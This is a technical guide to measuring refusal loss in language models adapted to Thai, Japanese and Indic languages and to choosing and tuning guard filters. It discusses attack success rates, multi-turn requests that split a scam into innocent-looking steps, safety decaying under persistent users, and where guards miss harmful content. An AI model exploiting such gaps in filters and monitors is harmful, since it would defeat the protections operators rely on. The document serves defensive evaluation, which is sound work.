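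Thai-specific prompts drew harmful responses more often than general ones, and Ukarapol and colleagues conclude that models need safety training adapted to the culture. But the two groups of prompts also differ in subject and source, so part of the gap may come from topics that models tend to refuse less often in any language. A measurement of lost refusal should keep the two rates separate, because the parent model may never have refused many of the Thai-specific prompts.

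The researchers also compared multilingual models with versions adapted to Thai or other Southeast Asian languages, and found that continued pretraining had no consistent effect on attack success. They suggest that the outcome depends on the training data, such as whether developers included safety examples or filtered out harmful text. The adapted models also had different instruction tuning from the original models, so the comparison reflects the whole adaptation rather than continued pretraining alone.

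This is evidence against the assumption that adaptation always makes a model less safe. It doesn't show that adaptation is harmless, because an inconsistent effect can include large losses in some models and gains in others. A developer therefore has to measure each adapted model. Two features of the test could also favour adapted models. It has no harmless prompts, so a model that refuses too much looks safe. And if the Typhoon 2 chat models were trained on the safety data that supplied 19.2% of the prompts (about 375), they had an advantage on those prompts.

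Published numbers for individual pairs are hard to obtain. Ukarapol and colleagues present the comparison only as a chart. The result files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, have fields for each model's base model and for its attack success on general and Thai-specific prompts. But the site's viewer can't display the files because some store model size as a whole number and others as a decimal.

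SCB DataX's *ThaiSafetyBench Leaderboard* lists an overall attack success rate of 10.99% for Typhoon2-70B, but the model's rates in the six risk areas range from 11.48% to 19.47%. An average cannot be lower than every number that goes into it, so the overall figure needs correcting before anyone uses it to compare Typhoon2-70B with its parent model.

To make the test cheaper to repeat, Ukarapol and colleagues also trained ThaiSafetyClassifier, a small model that labels a prompt and its answer together as safe or harmful. They trained and tested it on 46,893 pairs. On held-out pairs, its accuracy was 84.4% and its weighted F1, an average over the safe and harmful classes in proportion to their size, was 84.9 out of 100 (84.4 in the paper's abstract). These scores are less impressive than they look because 79.5% of the pairs were safe, so a classifier that labelled everything safe would have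 an accuracy of 79.5% and a weighted F1 of about 70. The published recall of 84.4% also appears to be an average over both classes, so the share of harmful pairs that the classifier catches remains unknown.

The held-out pairs may also have been too easy. The classifier's data contains 46,893 pairs, three fewer than 24 models would produce by answering all 1,954 prompts, so it almost certainly consists of the benchmark's own answers. If the researchers split these pairs at random, nearly every held-out prompt also appeared in training with another model's answer. The classifier reads at most 256 tokens of prompt and answer combined, so it misses anything harmful that comes later. A tester could use it to track changes between versions of a model, but should not rely on it as the only judge.

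### Japanese results in both directions

AnswerCarefully contains 1,800 questions with reference answers. The test set has 336 of these questions, six for each of 56 kinds of harm. Judges score each of a model's answers from 1 to 5, where 1 and 2 count as harmful and 4 and 5 as acceptable. A safe but useless answer gets a 3, so a model can't get a high acceptable rate by evading questions.

五十里 and colleagues tested 23 models on single AnswerCarefully prompts, including two adapted models and their parents.

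| Parent | Harmful answers | Adapted model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 32.7% | Llama 3.3 Swallow 70B v0.4 | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 8.3% | Qwen2.5 Bakeneko 32B v2 | 20.2% |

The Swallow model gave about a fifth as many harmful answers as its parent, while Bakeneko gave more than twice as many as its parent. The researchers do not state how many single prompts they used, but 22 of their 23 rates match a whole number of answers out of 336. If they used 336 prompts, chance would not plausibly explain either difference. The paper was not peer-reviewed, and a single judge model, gpt-oss-120b, labelled the answers. On a sample, its safe-or-harmful labels matched the majority of three human raters 82% of the time, while pairs of raters agreed with each other 77% of the time.

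An answer on AnswerCarefully can be rated harmful because of a factual error rather than a missing refusal. The guidelines in *LLMの安全性における大規模人手評価* (高橋, 鈴木 and 関根, 2025) count a false explanation of a blood test as harmful if the error concerns the main subject of the answer. Some of the Swallow model's advantage over Llama may therefore come from better knowledge of Japanese and Japan. A tester interested in refusal should label refusals separately, at least on the questions that ask for help with a crime.

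高橋 and colleagues also had people rate 12 models from 2024 on the 183 test questions of the first AnswerCarefully version. ELYZA's Japanese adaptation of Llama 3 8B Instruct gave fewer harmful answers than the original, and the Swallow adaptation gave more. The three models were next to each other in the ranking, so the differences may be small, and neither result supports a general rule about adaptation.

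Another weakness of AnswerCarefully as a test of adapted models is that its developers also meant it for training. When Suzuki and colleagues added the 1,464 development questions to the instruction data of a 13-billion-parameter Japanese model, harmful answers on the test set fell from 44.5% to 27.4%. Repeating those questions 16 times in the data reduced the rate to 15.3%. Training on them may make a model safer, but the gain may be smaller on other kinds of harmful requests. Testers should check the training data for these questions and add some unpublished prompts. A Japanese benchmark under development may help. *生成AIの安全性ベンチマークをAll Japan/One Teamで構築するプロジェクト* (関根, 2025) describes a plan to build it by March 2027 and keep the evaluation questions secret.

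### The gap in Indic languages

The only published comparison of an Indic model with its parent on plain harmful prompts appears to be the Nanda developers' own, against Llama in Hindi. Mondal and colleagues tested Nanda 10B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same persuasive Hindi prompts and found attack success rates of 68.3% for Nanda and 71.6% for Llama. But Nanda 10B is based on Llama 3, not Llama 3.1, and persuasive prompts measure resistance to manipulation as well as ordinary refusal.

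Garg and colleagues tested four models, including Sarvam-M, which its developers made by further training Mistral Small 3.1 for Indian languages. They did not test Mistral Small 3.1 itself, so their results can't show whether the adaptation weakened refusal. Because they published their judged responses, another team could make the comparison by collecting 2,394 answers from Mistral Small 3.1, one for each of the 399 prompts in each of six languages, with the same settings and judge. With 199 harmful prompts per language, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points at an attack success rate of 10%, so the comparison could detect a large loss of refusal in Hindi or Tamil but not a small one.

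## Deciding what a filter can take over from refusal

Once testers know which refusals an adapted model lacks, its operator has to decide which of them a filter can replace. A filter can block a harmful answer as completely as a refusal would, but everyone it blocks gets the same fixed message, whereas a model can fit its reply to the person and the request.

OpenAI's training method for GPT-5, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), teaches models to do more than decline. They answer harmless requests in full and give only general information where details would be dangerous. When even that would be unsafe, they decline, explain why and suggest an alternative. On the paper's helpfulness scale from 1 to 4, a bare refusal gets a 1. A filter's fixed message would also get a 1, or a 2 if it included general safety advice.

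Yuan and colleagues gave two otherwise matching models different safety training, teaching one to refuse plainly and the other to respond in this more helpful style. Human reviewers compared their replies to 2,000 prompts on topics related to illegal activity. They found the model trained in the more helpful style more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the plain-refusal model more helpful in 30%, and rated 90% and 87% of their replies as safe, respectively. The experiment did not include a filter, but a filter's fixed message has the same weakness as a plain refusal. How much helpfulness is lost by replacing refusal with a filter therefore depends on how the parent model refused. If it mostly used a single stock sentence, a fixed message is nearly as good.

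### Three messages to a chatbot

Suppose a company's chatbot runs an adapted model and receives three messages in Thai.

The first customer wants a text message that looks like it comes from the company and gets people to enter their card details. A good reply only has to withhold that message. A model might also offer to write a warning about such scams, but someone planning a fraud has little use for one, so a filter can take over this refusal almost completely.

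The second customer is writing about an unpaid bill and adds that they no longer want to live. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) defines the guard's self-harm category as content that encourages self-harm or describes methods. The message does neither, so it is safe by that definition, but the guard's policy also covers prompts that raise potentially harmful topics, so the guard might flag it. If it does, a person in distress gets a message saying that the chatbot can't help with this request. Otherwise, the reply depends entirely on the adapted model, which may have lost its supportive replies along with its refusals. The operator needs a separate route for such messages, with a reply approved by a professional and a way to reach a person.

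The third customer asks how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous for a two-year-old, because the packet is open and some are missing. The question resembles a request for a self-harm or poisoning method, but the parent urgently needs to be told to call a doctor or the emergency services. Blocking the question could cause serious harm. A model that refuses too readily could make the same mistake, though it might still mention the emergency number. The best a filter can do here is let the question through, and the answer's quality then depends on the model.

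A filter can therefore replace a refusal when a good reply would only have stopped the exchange. In other cases, the operator has to improve the model's own replies or write special ones.

### What a filter offers that refusal does not

An operator can change a guard without retraining the chat model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's technical report on its guard, lists separate updating and monitoring among the advantages of guards. If a new scam spreads in Thailand, the operator can add examples of it to the guard's training data. The guard can also stay in place when the developer moves from Llama to Qwen, although the new combination needs testing. The developer has to check refusal training for each new model, and often repeat it.

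Operators can also adjust a filter to their service. Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and the operator chooses whether to treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). With the 8B version, strict mode did better on one English set of prompts (an F1 of 91.4, against 76.0 for loose mode), while loose mode did better on another (81.3 against 68.8). The two sets use different thresholds for what counts as harmful, and operators' thresholds differ too.

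Finally, a guard gives the operator a label and often a category for every message, so problems are easy to count and review. The version of Qwen3Guard that checks finished answers also reports whether an answer is a refusal. An operator could use this to track how often the adapted model still refuses on its own.

### Before the model, after it, or both

An input filter saves the compute needed to generate an answer and works even if the adapted model would comply with everything. But it has only the wording of the request to judge by, so it can treat two requests for the same information differently. OpenAI's o3 made this mistake when Yuan and colleagues asked it in two ways for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. It answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded suspicious.

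An output filter can stop a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question, and it can let through a careful partial answer that an input filter would have prevented. A lenient input filter with a strict output filter is therefore sensible for an adapted model that still handles many risky requests well. If the model has almost no refusals left, a stricter input filter does less harm, because there are few good replies for it to prevent. Using two filters catches more harmful exchanges but also blocks more harmless ones.

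HaloGuard 1.0 checks only prompts. Qwen3Guard can also check a prompt, but if it is given the model's answer as well, it judges the answer instead, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Qwen3Guard*.

### Finished answers and streams

Chatbots usually show an answer while the model is still writing it. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) points out that if an output filter checks only finished text, the service must either hold back the whole answer or show unchecked text.

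*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes releasing the answer in short pieces and checking each one before it is released. The paper estimates the delay for an average answer of 160 tokens, split into 16 pieces, with a guard that takes 36 milliseconds per check. The last column below applies these averages to a model that writes 40 tokens per second.

| Method | Delay added by the checks | Wait for the first words |
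|---|---|---|
| Check the finished answer | 36 ms | about 4 seconds |
| Stop writing during each check | 576 ms | about 0.3 seconds |
| Check each piece while the model writes the next | 36 ms | about 0.3 seconds |

The third method works well as long as the guard checks a piece of text faster than the model writes one. At 320 tokens per second, the guard could no longer keep up, and the added delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

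Yu and colleagues divide answers at punctuation marks. Thai writers rarely mark the end of a sentence with punctuation, so a Thai service would need another rule, such as dividing at spaces or after a fixed number of tokens, and would have to test the guard on the resulting pieces.

Some guards label every token as it appears. The Qwen Team found that its token-by-token guard scored about two points lower on average than its guard for finished text. Such a guard can also react too late. Kavumba and colleagues at the Japanese developer SB Intuitions tested theirs on 813 unsafe answers. The 8B version flagged 92.6% of them by the end of the first unsafe sentence and 2.5% later, and it missed 4.9%. Even a flag at the end of that sentence comes too late if the user has already read it, so the service should still hold back a little text until the guard has checked it.

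Running an ordinary guard repeatedly on an unfinished answer takes a lot of computation, because the guard reprocesses the whole text at each check. With a check every 32 tokens, it processes a total of 480 tokens for a 160-token answer and 40,800 for a 1,600-token answer. Repeated checks also create more chances for a false alarm. On Yu and colleagues' own test set, which includes the model's reasoning as well as its answers, the 8B version of Qwen3Guard meant for finished text flagged 45% of safe responses at some point. On four other test sets, it flagged between 5% and 20% of safe responses.

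An 8B guard also takes about 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight, as much as an 8B chat model. Smaller guards need less memory, but developers disagree about whether they are good enough. HaloGuard 1.0 comes in a 0.8B version that its developers rank above much larger guards. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) chose not to build a Southeast Asian guard smaller than 4B because they considered models of about half a billion weights too unreliable for safety.

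### Labels, scores and actions

A guard that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" is simple to use but gives the operator no threshold to adjust. If the guard returns a score, the operator can set two thresholds, block everything above the upper one, and send anything between them to a person. HaloGuard 1.0 returns a category with a confidence score. Its developers suggest blocking a clear request for help with hacking and passing a doubtful request for professional advice to a larger model or a human reviewer.

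Guards' scores are least reliable on borderline messages, where the operator needs them most. Tasawong and colleagues compared guards' scores with human ratings of how harmful Southeast Asian examples were. Every guard had trouble separating the examples people had rated as sensitive, the middle group, from the clearly safe and clearly harmful ones. Moving a threshold slightly within this range may therefore change which messages the service blocks without improving its decisions. Human review of these messages is more useful, if the service has the staff.

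To label their training data more carefully, Tasawong and colleagues had a model reason about each example ten times and combined the results. This method was more than a hundred times slower than a guard that reasons once, so it is impractical in a live chat, but an operator could use it overnight to recheck a sample of logged conversations.

Blocking is the simplest action, but the code can also ask the customer to clarify, or discard the answer and have another model write a new one. The parent model could do this if it refuses reliably in Thai. *SafeMT* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, describes a moderator that reminds the model of its safety policy during the conversation. The reminders helped those models, but they may do less for an adapted model that never learned to refuse.

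### Harm that no single message shows

A customer might ask what the company's payment reminders look like, then how it addresses older customers, and finally for a friendly reminder with a different link. Each request looks harmless, but together they produce a scam. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), another test of models that handle images and text, includes conversations in which models refused an unsafe request but later gave detailed help when the user split it into innocent-looking questions. A guard that receives only the latest message can fail in the same way. Models can also become less safe when a user persists. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) found that three open-weight models gave safe replies 85% to 100% of the time on the first turn, but only 15% to 44% by turn 101. The study used only two harmful prompts, so the exact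 rates may not apply elsewhere.

Qwen3Guard accepts the earlier conversation along with the latest message or answer, but the operator's code has to supply that conversation. The conversation must also fit within the guard's input limit, which is only 256 tokens for ThaiSafetyClassifier. HaloGuard 1.0 can check a long document one window at a time. This finds a harmful passage anywhere in the document but may miss harm that is only clear when distant passages are read together. The windowed check also runs in the background, so the service has to wait for it to finish before letting the model act on the document.

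Chatbots that use tools need protection beyond a guard. "Send the refund to this account" is harmless as text but harmful if the account belongs to a thief. A guard can't check who owns the account, so the code that carries out the refund has to. For this reason, HaloGuard 1.0 is meant for operators to combine with limits on tools and human review.

### A specification for a Thai customer-service chatbot

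This specification is for an invented mobile-phone company whose adapted model refuses few harmful requests. It assumes a guard with the labels safe, controversial and unsafe. The numbers are starting points to adjust after testing.

1. Scope: The chatbot answers questions in Thai about bills, phone plans and repairs.
2. Distress and emergencies: Before any other check, a Thai classifier or phrase list looks for signs of suicidal thoughts or a medical emergency. The code then sends a reply approved by a health professional, with the crisis line (number to fill in) and the emergency service (number to fill in), and alerts staff. Messages that the guard assigns to its self-harm category get the same reply. Cover outside office hours: to fill in.
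3. Input filter: The guard reads the new message and the ten messages before it. If the label is unsafe, the code sends the fixed message. Controversial messages go on to the model.
4. Output filter: The guard reads the same conversation and the finished answer. The code shows the answer only if the label is safe. Otherwise it sends the fixed message.
5. Length: The model writes at most 150 tokens, which takes just under four seconds at 40 tokens per second. If the conversation exceeds the guard's input limit, the code drops the oldest messages first. If the new message alone is too long, the code asks the customer to shorten it.
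6. Fixed message: A native speaker writes it. It explains that the chatbot can't help with this, doesn't accuse the customer of anything, and offers a transfer to staff.
7. Tools: The model can look up the customer's own bill and book a repair. The code verifies the customer's identity each time. Only staff can issue refunds or change account details.
8. Guard failure: If the guard returns no label within one second, the code withholds the answer and offers a transfer to staff.
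9. Records: The code logs the time, label, category, action, and versions of the model and guard. It keeps the text of flagged exchanges and a random 1% of the others. People with access and storage period: to fill in after legal advice.
10. Review: Every week, a Thai speaker reads a sample of blocked and unblocked exchanges and reports errors to the team that maintains the guard.
11. Launch and changes: The team tests the model and guard together in Thai before launch and after every change to either. Highest acceptable attack success rate and share of harmless messages blocked: to fill in before testing begins.

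## Choosing a guard that works in Japanese, Thai or an Indic language

An operator can shorten the list of candidate guards by checking which languages each developer claims to cover.

| Guard | Japanese | Thai | Indic languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | No | Yes | Hindi |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | No | No | None |
| PolyGuard (academic) | Yes | Yes | Hindi |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Yes | Yes | Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and others |
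| Typhoon2-Safety (SCB 10X) | No | Yes | None |
| SEA-Guard (AI Singapore and others) | No | Yes | Tamil |
| IndicGuard (L3Cube) | No | No | Ten, including Hindi, Tamil and Bengali |
| HaloGuard 1.0 (Astroware AI) | Yes | Yes | Nine, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu |

Coverage can change between versions, so the operator should read the model card for the exact model they plan to download. A guard may also work poorly in a listed language, because developers often add languages by machine-translating English training data, and this can go wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that a guard trained only in English missed many more harmful prompts once they were translated. When the developers translated only the harmful examples, an early version learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers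 then translated each harmful prompt together with a harmless one on the same topic.

### What English scores predicted for Thai

The best-known warning against relying on English scores came in December 2024, when Pipatanakul and colleagues released Typhoon2-Safety. SCB 10X's *Model Card for Typhoon Safety Model* gives the average F1 of five guards on six benchmarks in English and Thai.

| Guard | English | Thai |
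|---|---|---|
| Typhoon2-Safety | 77.5 | 76.1 |
| WildGuard-7B | 76.5 | 33.4 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 67.7 | 63.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 67.5 | 56.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 51.7 | 51.8 |
| Random guessing | 41.8 | 42.0 |

WildGuard ranked second in English but last in Thai. Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 8B scored almost the same in English, but in Thai the older Llama Guard 2 was seven points ahead.

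Two of these results need careful interpretation. Most of Llama Guard 3 8B's fall comes from HarmBench, where its F1 dropped from 84.7 to 37.5. On the other five benchmarks it lost only 3.5 points on average. Llama Guard 3 1B scored almost the same in both languages, and on five of the six benchmarks its scores are close to those of a guard that flags everything. Yet the SEA-Guard paper by Tasawong and colleagues found that it flagged only 12.4% of harmless English prompts and 10.8% of harmless Thai ones. Something in the Typhoon team's set-up, such as the input format, may have interfered with the 1B guard. WildGuard's large drop is more credible, because the same set-up gave it a high score in English.

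### How much of Typhoon2-Safety's lead is real

Typhoon2-Safety has 279 million parameters and returns a probability for each of its two labels. It is built on mDeBERTa, a multilingual model that processes text but does not generate it. Its developers trained it on a dataset about sensitive topics in Thailand and on the English data used to train WildGuard.

Its lead comes largely from the Thai Topic benchmark. In Thai, Typhoon2-Safety scored 88.5 on it, while the other guards scored between 42.2 and 50.9, no better than random guessing. Better Thai cannot explain the gap, which was about as wide in English. Typhoon2-Safety had learned from its training data which statements about the monarchy, gambling or cannabis its developers count as harmful, and the other guards had not. If the test items came from the same collection as the training examples, as the names suggest, a high score is to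 be expected.

If Thai Topic is left out of the averages, WildGuard leads Typhoon2-Safety in English by 81.0 to 75.2. In Thai, Typhoon2-Safety still leads, but its margin over Llama Guard 2 shrinks from 12.5 points to 6.4. Typhoon2-Safety trained on data related to the WildGuard benchmark, but leaving that benchmark out as well hardly changes the margin.

The remaining lead was measured on Thai translations of English benchmarks, which contain few requests that only a Thai user would make. A gain of six points was still a real advance for such a small guard. The newer comparisons by Tasawong and colleagues leave the guard out, so it is unknown whether it still leads.

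### Newer guards on Thai answers

SEA-Guard, released in February 2026, is a family of guards with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters. To train it, Tasawong and colleagues had a Southeast Asian language model write prompts about subjects such as local food, festivals and politics, and had four models answer them. This produced 870,000 examples per language. Native speakers checked a sample of 3,200 and judged 8% to be poor in both writing and labelling, but only two of the 32 checkers were Thai.

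The main test for SEA-Guard, *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), comes from the same research group. It contains 13,830 prompts and 7,810 answers in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, including Thai and Tamil. Its general part has 600 prompts with answers in each language, all originally from three English collections. Google's translation system translated them, and native speakers corrected the translations, sometimes making the wording ruder, as a real user's might be.

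The table below shows how seven guards performed on the Thai answers in this general part. The SEA-Guard paper gives F1, AUC and the false positive rate. Recall can be calculated from these figures because the published rates are consistent with a set of 251 harmful and 349 harmless answers.

| Guard | F1 | Recall | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard-4B | 81.0 | 88% | 21.5% | 88.6 |
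| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 80.9 | 90% | 23.5% | 90.6 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 8B | 79.0 | 85% | 21.5% | 89.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 74.0 | 63% | 5.7% | 88.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 64.1 | 49% | 3.4% | 83.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 62.9 | 51% | 7.4% | 79.3 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 29.7 | 18% | 2.0% | 76.0 |

SEA-Guard-4B has the highest F1 of these guards, but it flags more than one in five harmless answers. A service that blocked all of these would annoy many of its users. ShieldGemma 2B rarely flags harmless answers but misses 82% of the harmful ones. Llama Guard 4 is newer and larger than Llama Guard 3 8B but did worse on Thai, so upgrading to a developer's latest guard can reduce protection in a particular language.

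### Reading AUC and moving the threshold

A guard usually computes a score for each text, such as the probability it assigns to the word "unsafe", and flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5. The choice of threshold affects F1, recall and the false positive rate, but not AUC. In this comparison, AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows the guard's precision at every level of recall as the threshold falls. Many other papers use "AUC" for the area under a different curve. A perfect guard would have an AUC of 100, while one that scored these Thai answers at random would have an AUC of about 42, the percentage of the answers that are harmful.

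ShieldGemma 2B tends to give harmful Thai answers higher scores than harmless ones, since its AUC of 76.0 is well above 42. But at a threshold of 0.5, it flags only 18% of the harmful answers. About 87% of its flags are correct.

The curve also shows that a lower threshold would help. Precision never exceeds 1, so the part of the curve up to a recall of 0.18 covers an area of at most 0.18. The remaining area, at least 0.58, must lie over the other 0.82 of the recall range. The average precision there is therefore at least

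(0.76 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.71

An operator who lowered the threshold could catch many more harmful answers, and typically at least seven in ten flags would be correct on this test set. ShieldGemma 2B would then be a usable guard, though the best guards' scores separate harmful from harmless answers better.

On Thai answers, SEA-Guard-4B leads Llama Guard 3 8B by seven points on F1, but their AUCs are almost identical (88.6 and 88.7). Much of SEA-Guard-4B's lead therefore comes from flagging more readily, and Llama Guard 3 8B might do about as well with a lower threshold.

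Tasawong and colleagues found the same problem when they tried a range of thresholds on their benchmark. The F1 scores of Llama Guard 3 8B and ShieldGemma 9B peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell at higher thresholds. Changing the threshold had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, a general chat model that they instructed to act as a guard, and it flagged too much at most settings.

A threshold that works in English may fail in another language. On the general prompts, ShieldGemma 2B's F1 fell from 44.8 in English to 32.9 in Thai and 27.2 in Tamil, while its AUC fell only from 83.1 in English to 80.9 in Thai and 79.1 in Tamil. The guard still ranked the prompts nearly as well, but more of the harmful ones scored below the threshold. A multilingual service may therefore need a separate threshold for each language.

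To set the guard's threshold, an operator could collect 1,000 harmless Thai messages from real users and decide that the guard may block at most 2% of them. They run the guard on all 1,000, sort the scores, and place the threshold between the 20th and 21st highest. They then measure recall at that threshold on a set of harmful Thai messages to see how much protection they get at the chosen false positive rate. The operator should confirm both rates on messages they did not use to set the threshold, because the threshold will fit the original sample slightly too well.

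### Translated and native-written tests

On the general part of *SEA-SafeguardBench*, the guards' average AUC on prompts was 5.7 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English. It was 6.1 and 5.4 points lower on the two parts about local culture. Individual guards varied widely around these averages, and Tamil and Burmese were the hardest languages.

The "in-the-wild" part of the benchmark is closest to the prompts a local service would receive. Native speakers chose topics from their own countries and wrote one safe and one unsafe prompt about each, in both English and the local language. The Thai set has 210 safe and 210 unsafe prompts. The counts in the table are calculated from the F1 scores and false positive rates in the SEA-Guard paper.

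| Guard | Harmful flagged (of 210) | Harmless flagged (of 210) |
|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard-4B | 160 | 5 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 8B | 160 | 7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 143 | 6 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 81 | 16 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 75 | 3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 72 | 3 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 5 | 1 |

Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 of 79.5 on the translated Thai prompts but only 52.1 on these prompts about Thai subject matter. An operator who had tested it only on translations would have expected it to catch about 71% of harmful prompts, but it caught 36%. At least at its default threshold, the guard had trouble with the subject matter rather than the language, since it did slightly worse on the English versions of the same prompts (48.7). The threshold again mattered a lot for ShieldGemma 2B, which caught 5 of 210 harmful prompts despite an AUC of 90.6.

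SEA-Guard has an advantage here because the same group designed its training data and the test, probably with similar ideas of what counts as harmful. PolyGuard caught just as many without this advantage. The harmless prompts may also be easier to classify than real traffic, because prompts that people write to be safe may rarely be borderline. That would help explain why the guards flagged so few of them.

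The hardest part of the benchmark covers taboos in each country. The researchers used templates to turn these taboos into requests for articles, instructions or misleading claims, and GPT-4o answered them in English. Professional translators then produced the local-language versions. Four annotators labelled each example, and the researchers labelled examples without a majority "sensitive". Thai annotators, for instance, disagreed about whether criticism of the royal family was safe.

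Average AUC for prompts was about 36 points lower than on the general part, in English as well as in the local languages. Part of this drop comes from how the prompts were labelled rather than from a failure to understand culture. The researchers counted sensitive prompts as safe, which left few harmful ones, and precision falls when harmful items are rare. In the Myanmar set, the published rates imply only about 8 harmful prompts out of 215, and no guard's AUC reached 25. The comparison is fairer for answers, because the researchers counted sensitive ones as harmful. Average AUC for answers was still 21 points lower, so the guards do have trouble with cultural content, but less than the prompt scores suggest.

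Some of these errors are disagreements about policy. SEA-Guard-4B flagged 38.8% of the Thai prompts that counted as safe in this part, and Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 14.4%. SEA-Guard would be too strict for an operator who wants to allow criticism of institutions, but one who wants to avoid every sensitive subject might prefer it.

An operator who needs an output filter should also check how a guard handles harmful answers to harmless prompts. Tasawong and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 8B mislabelled more than 99% of these prompt-answer pairs, often by classifying both the prompt and the answer as safe. Hiding the prompt from the guard was not a general solution, because the guard then missed more of the harmful answers to harmful prompts.

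An adapted model can serve as a guard. Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B, a chat model adapted to Southeast Asian languages, had an average AUC of 84.2 when asked to label the benchmark's prompts, compared with 80.2 for Llama Guard 3 8B. Telling it to consider the country's norms raised its score on the taboo prompts by 7.3 points in the local languages. The same instruction slightly lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which suggests that it helps only if the model has already learned about the culture. Running a model of this size on every message takes a lot of compute, but it could label a test set.

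### Indic languages

Tamil is the only Indic language in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, and its cultural prompts are about Singapore rather than India. On the general prompts translated into Tamil, SEA-Guard-12B, Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B and Llama Guard 3 8B all had an AUC of about 91. At their default thresholds, they flagged 29.9%, 23.5% and 11.2% of the harmless prompts, respectively. Llama Guard 4 had a lower AUC, 76.2, and flagged 45.4% of the harmless Tamil prompts.

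The list of supported languages is worth checking because a guard can perform much worse in languages outside it. PolyGuard's 8B version had an F1 of 84.9 on native-written prompts in Thai, a supported language, but only 64.8 on those in Tamil, which is unsupported. A guard can still work in an unsupported language by transfer from related ones, but the operator should not count on it.

The most detailed results for India's languages are for a guard released in June 2026. Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (*IndicGuard*, 2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to label prompts and answers in ten Indic languages and English. The table gives F1 scores for prompts on the full test and on the part about religion, caste and other cultural subjects.

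| Language | Complete test | Cultural part |
|---|---|---|
| English | 89.1 | 84.7 |
| Hindi | 88.7 | 84.9 |
| Gujarati | 88.6 | 85.4 |
| Marathi | 88.6 | 86.3 |
| Telugu | 88.1 | 84.6 |
| Punjabi | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Kannada | 88.0 | 85.9 |
| Bengali | 87.8 | 84.9 |
| Urdu | 87.4 | 85.4 |
| Malayalam | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| Tamil | 87.2 | 84.4 |

The guard also worked to some extent in six languages that were not in its training data, with scores from 75.3 in Konkani to 83.9 in Nepali.

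The scores for the ten languages are very similar, probably because the guard was trained and tested on the same kind of translated text. Bramhecha and colleagues used Google Translate to produce both sets of data, translating the general and adversarial examples from English and the cultural ones from Hindi. Real messages in Tamil or Bengali, with slang, spelling mistakes and local references, could be considerably harder to classify. The F1 is an average over the safe and unsafe classes, so it isn't comparable with the F1 scores for Thai above.

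The developers' claim that IndicGuard never flags a harmless prompt is doubtful. They tested it on XSTest, an English set of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. The published percentages fit 450 prompts of which only one was counted as safe, so the false positive rate of 0% appears to be based on a single prompt. The percentages also imply that the guard flagged 263 prompts. If the researchers used the standard set, at least 63 of those were safe, which is a false positive rate of 25% or more. An operator should measure this rate again before using the guard.

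### Japanese and PolyGuardPrompts

None of these comparisons includes Japanese. The candidates for Japanese are Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard and, for prompts only, HaloGuard 1.0. Developers often test multilingual guards on PolyGuardPrompts, which translates WildGuard's English test set of 1,725 prompts. It has 29,325 prompts in 17 languages, including Japanese, Thai and Hindi. People checked only part of the translations and labels. Tasawong and colleagues classify the set as lacking cultural content, so a high Japanese score would show that a guard recognises American-style requests in translated Japanese.

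Developers have also used WildGuard's training data widely. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists 49,550 WildGuard records among its training sources, so good results on PolyGuardPrompts may partly reflect familiarity with that style of prompt. The 0.8B version's headline F1 of 90.9 is an average over seven mostly English benchmarks and doesn't measure performance in Japanese specifically. The guard's developers did train it on Japanese text, which a large Qwen model translated from English with instructions to keep the original tone. But they translated only plain requests and their harmless counterparts, leaving the examples disguised with role-play, odd spacing or other methods in English. An operator should therefore test disguised requests in Japanese separately.

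A Japanese operator can build a better test from existing material. The Japanese safety boundary test pairs similar safe and unsafe prompts, and AnswerCarefully contains questions about harms that Japanese annotators wrote themselves. Both were designed to test chat models, and a question can be safe to ask even when a careless answer to it would be harmful, so a native speaker first has to label each prompt according to the service's own policy.

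### Mixed languages and romanised text

Many people in India type Hindi in Latin letters or switch between Hindi and English within a sentence. "Mujhe fake bank message likhna hai" means "I want to write a fake bank message", and a guard that knows Hindi only in the Devanagari script may not recognise it. The HaloGuard team told its translation model to write Hindi only in Devanagari. Bramhecha and colleagues name mixed-language conversation as a special difficulty of Indian languages, but a test set from Google Translate contains little of it. Neither guard appears to have a published score for romanised or mixed Hindi, so a high score for "Hindi" should be read as a score for Hindi in Devanagari.

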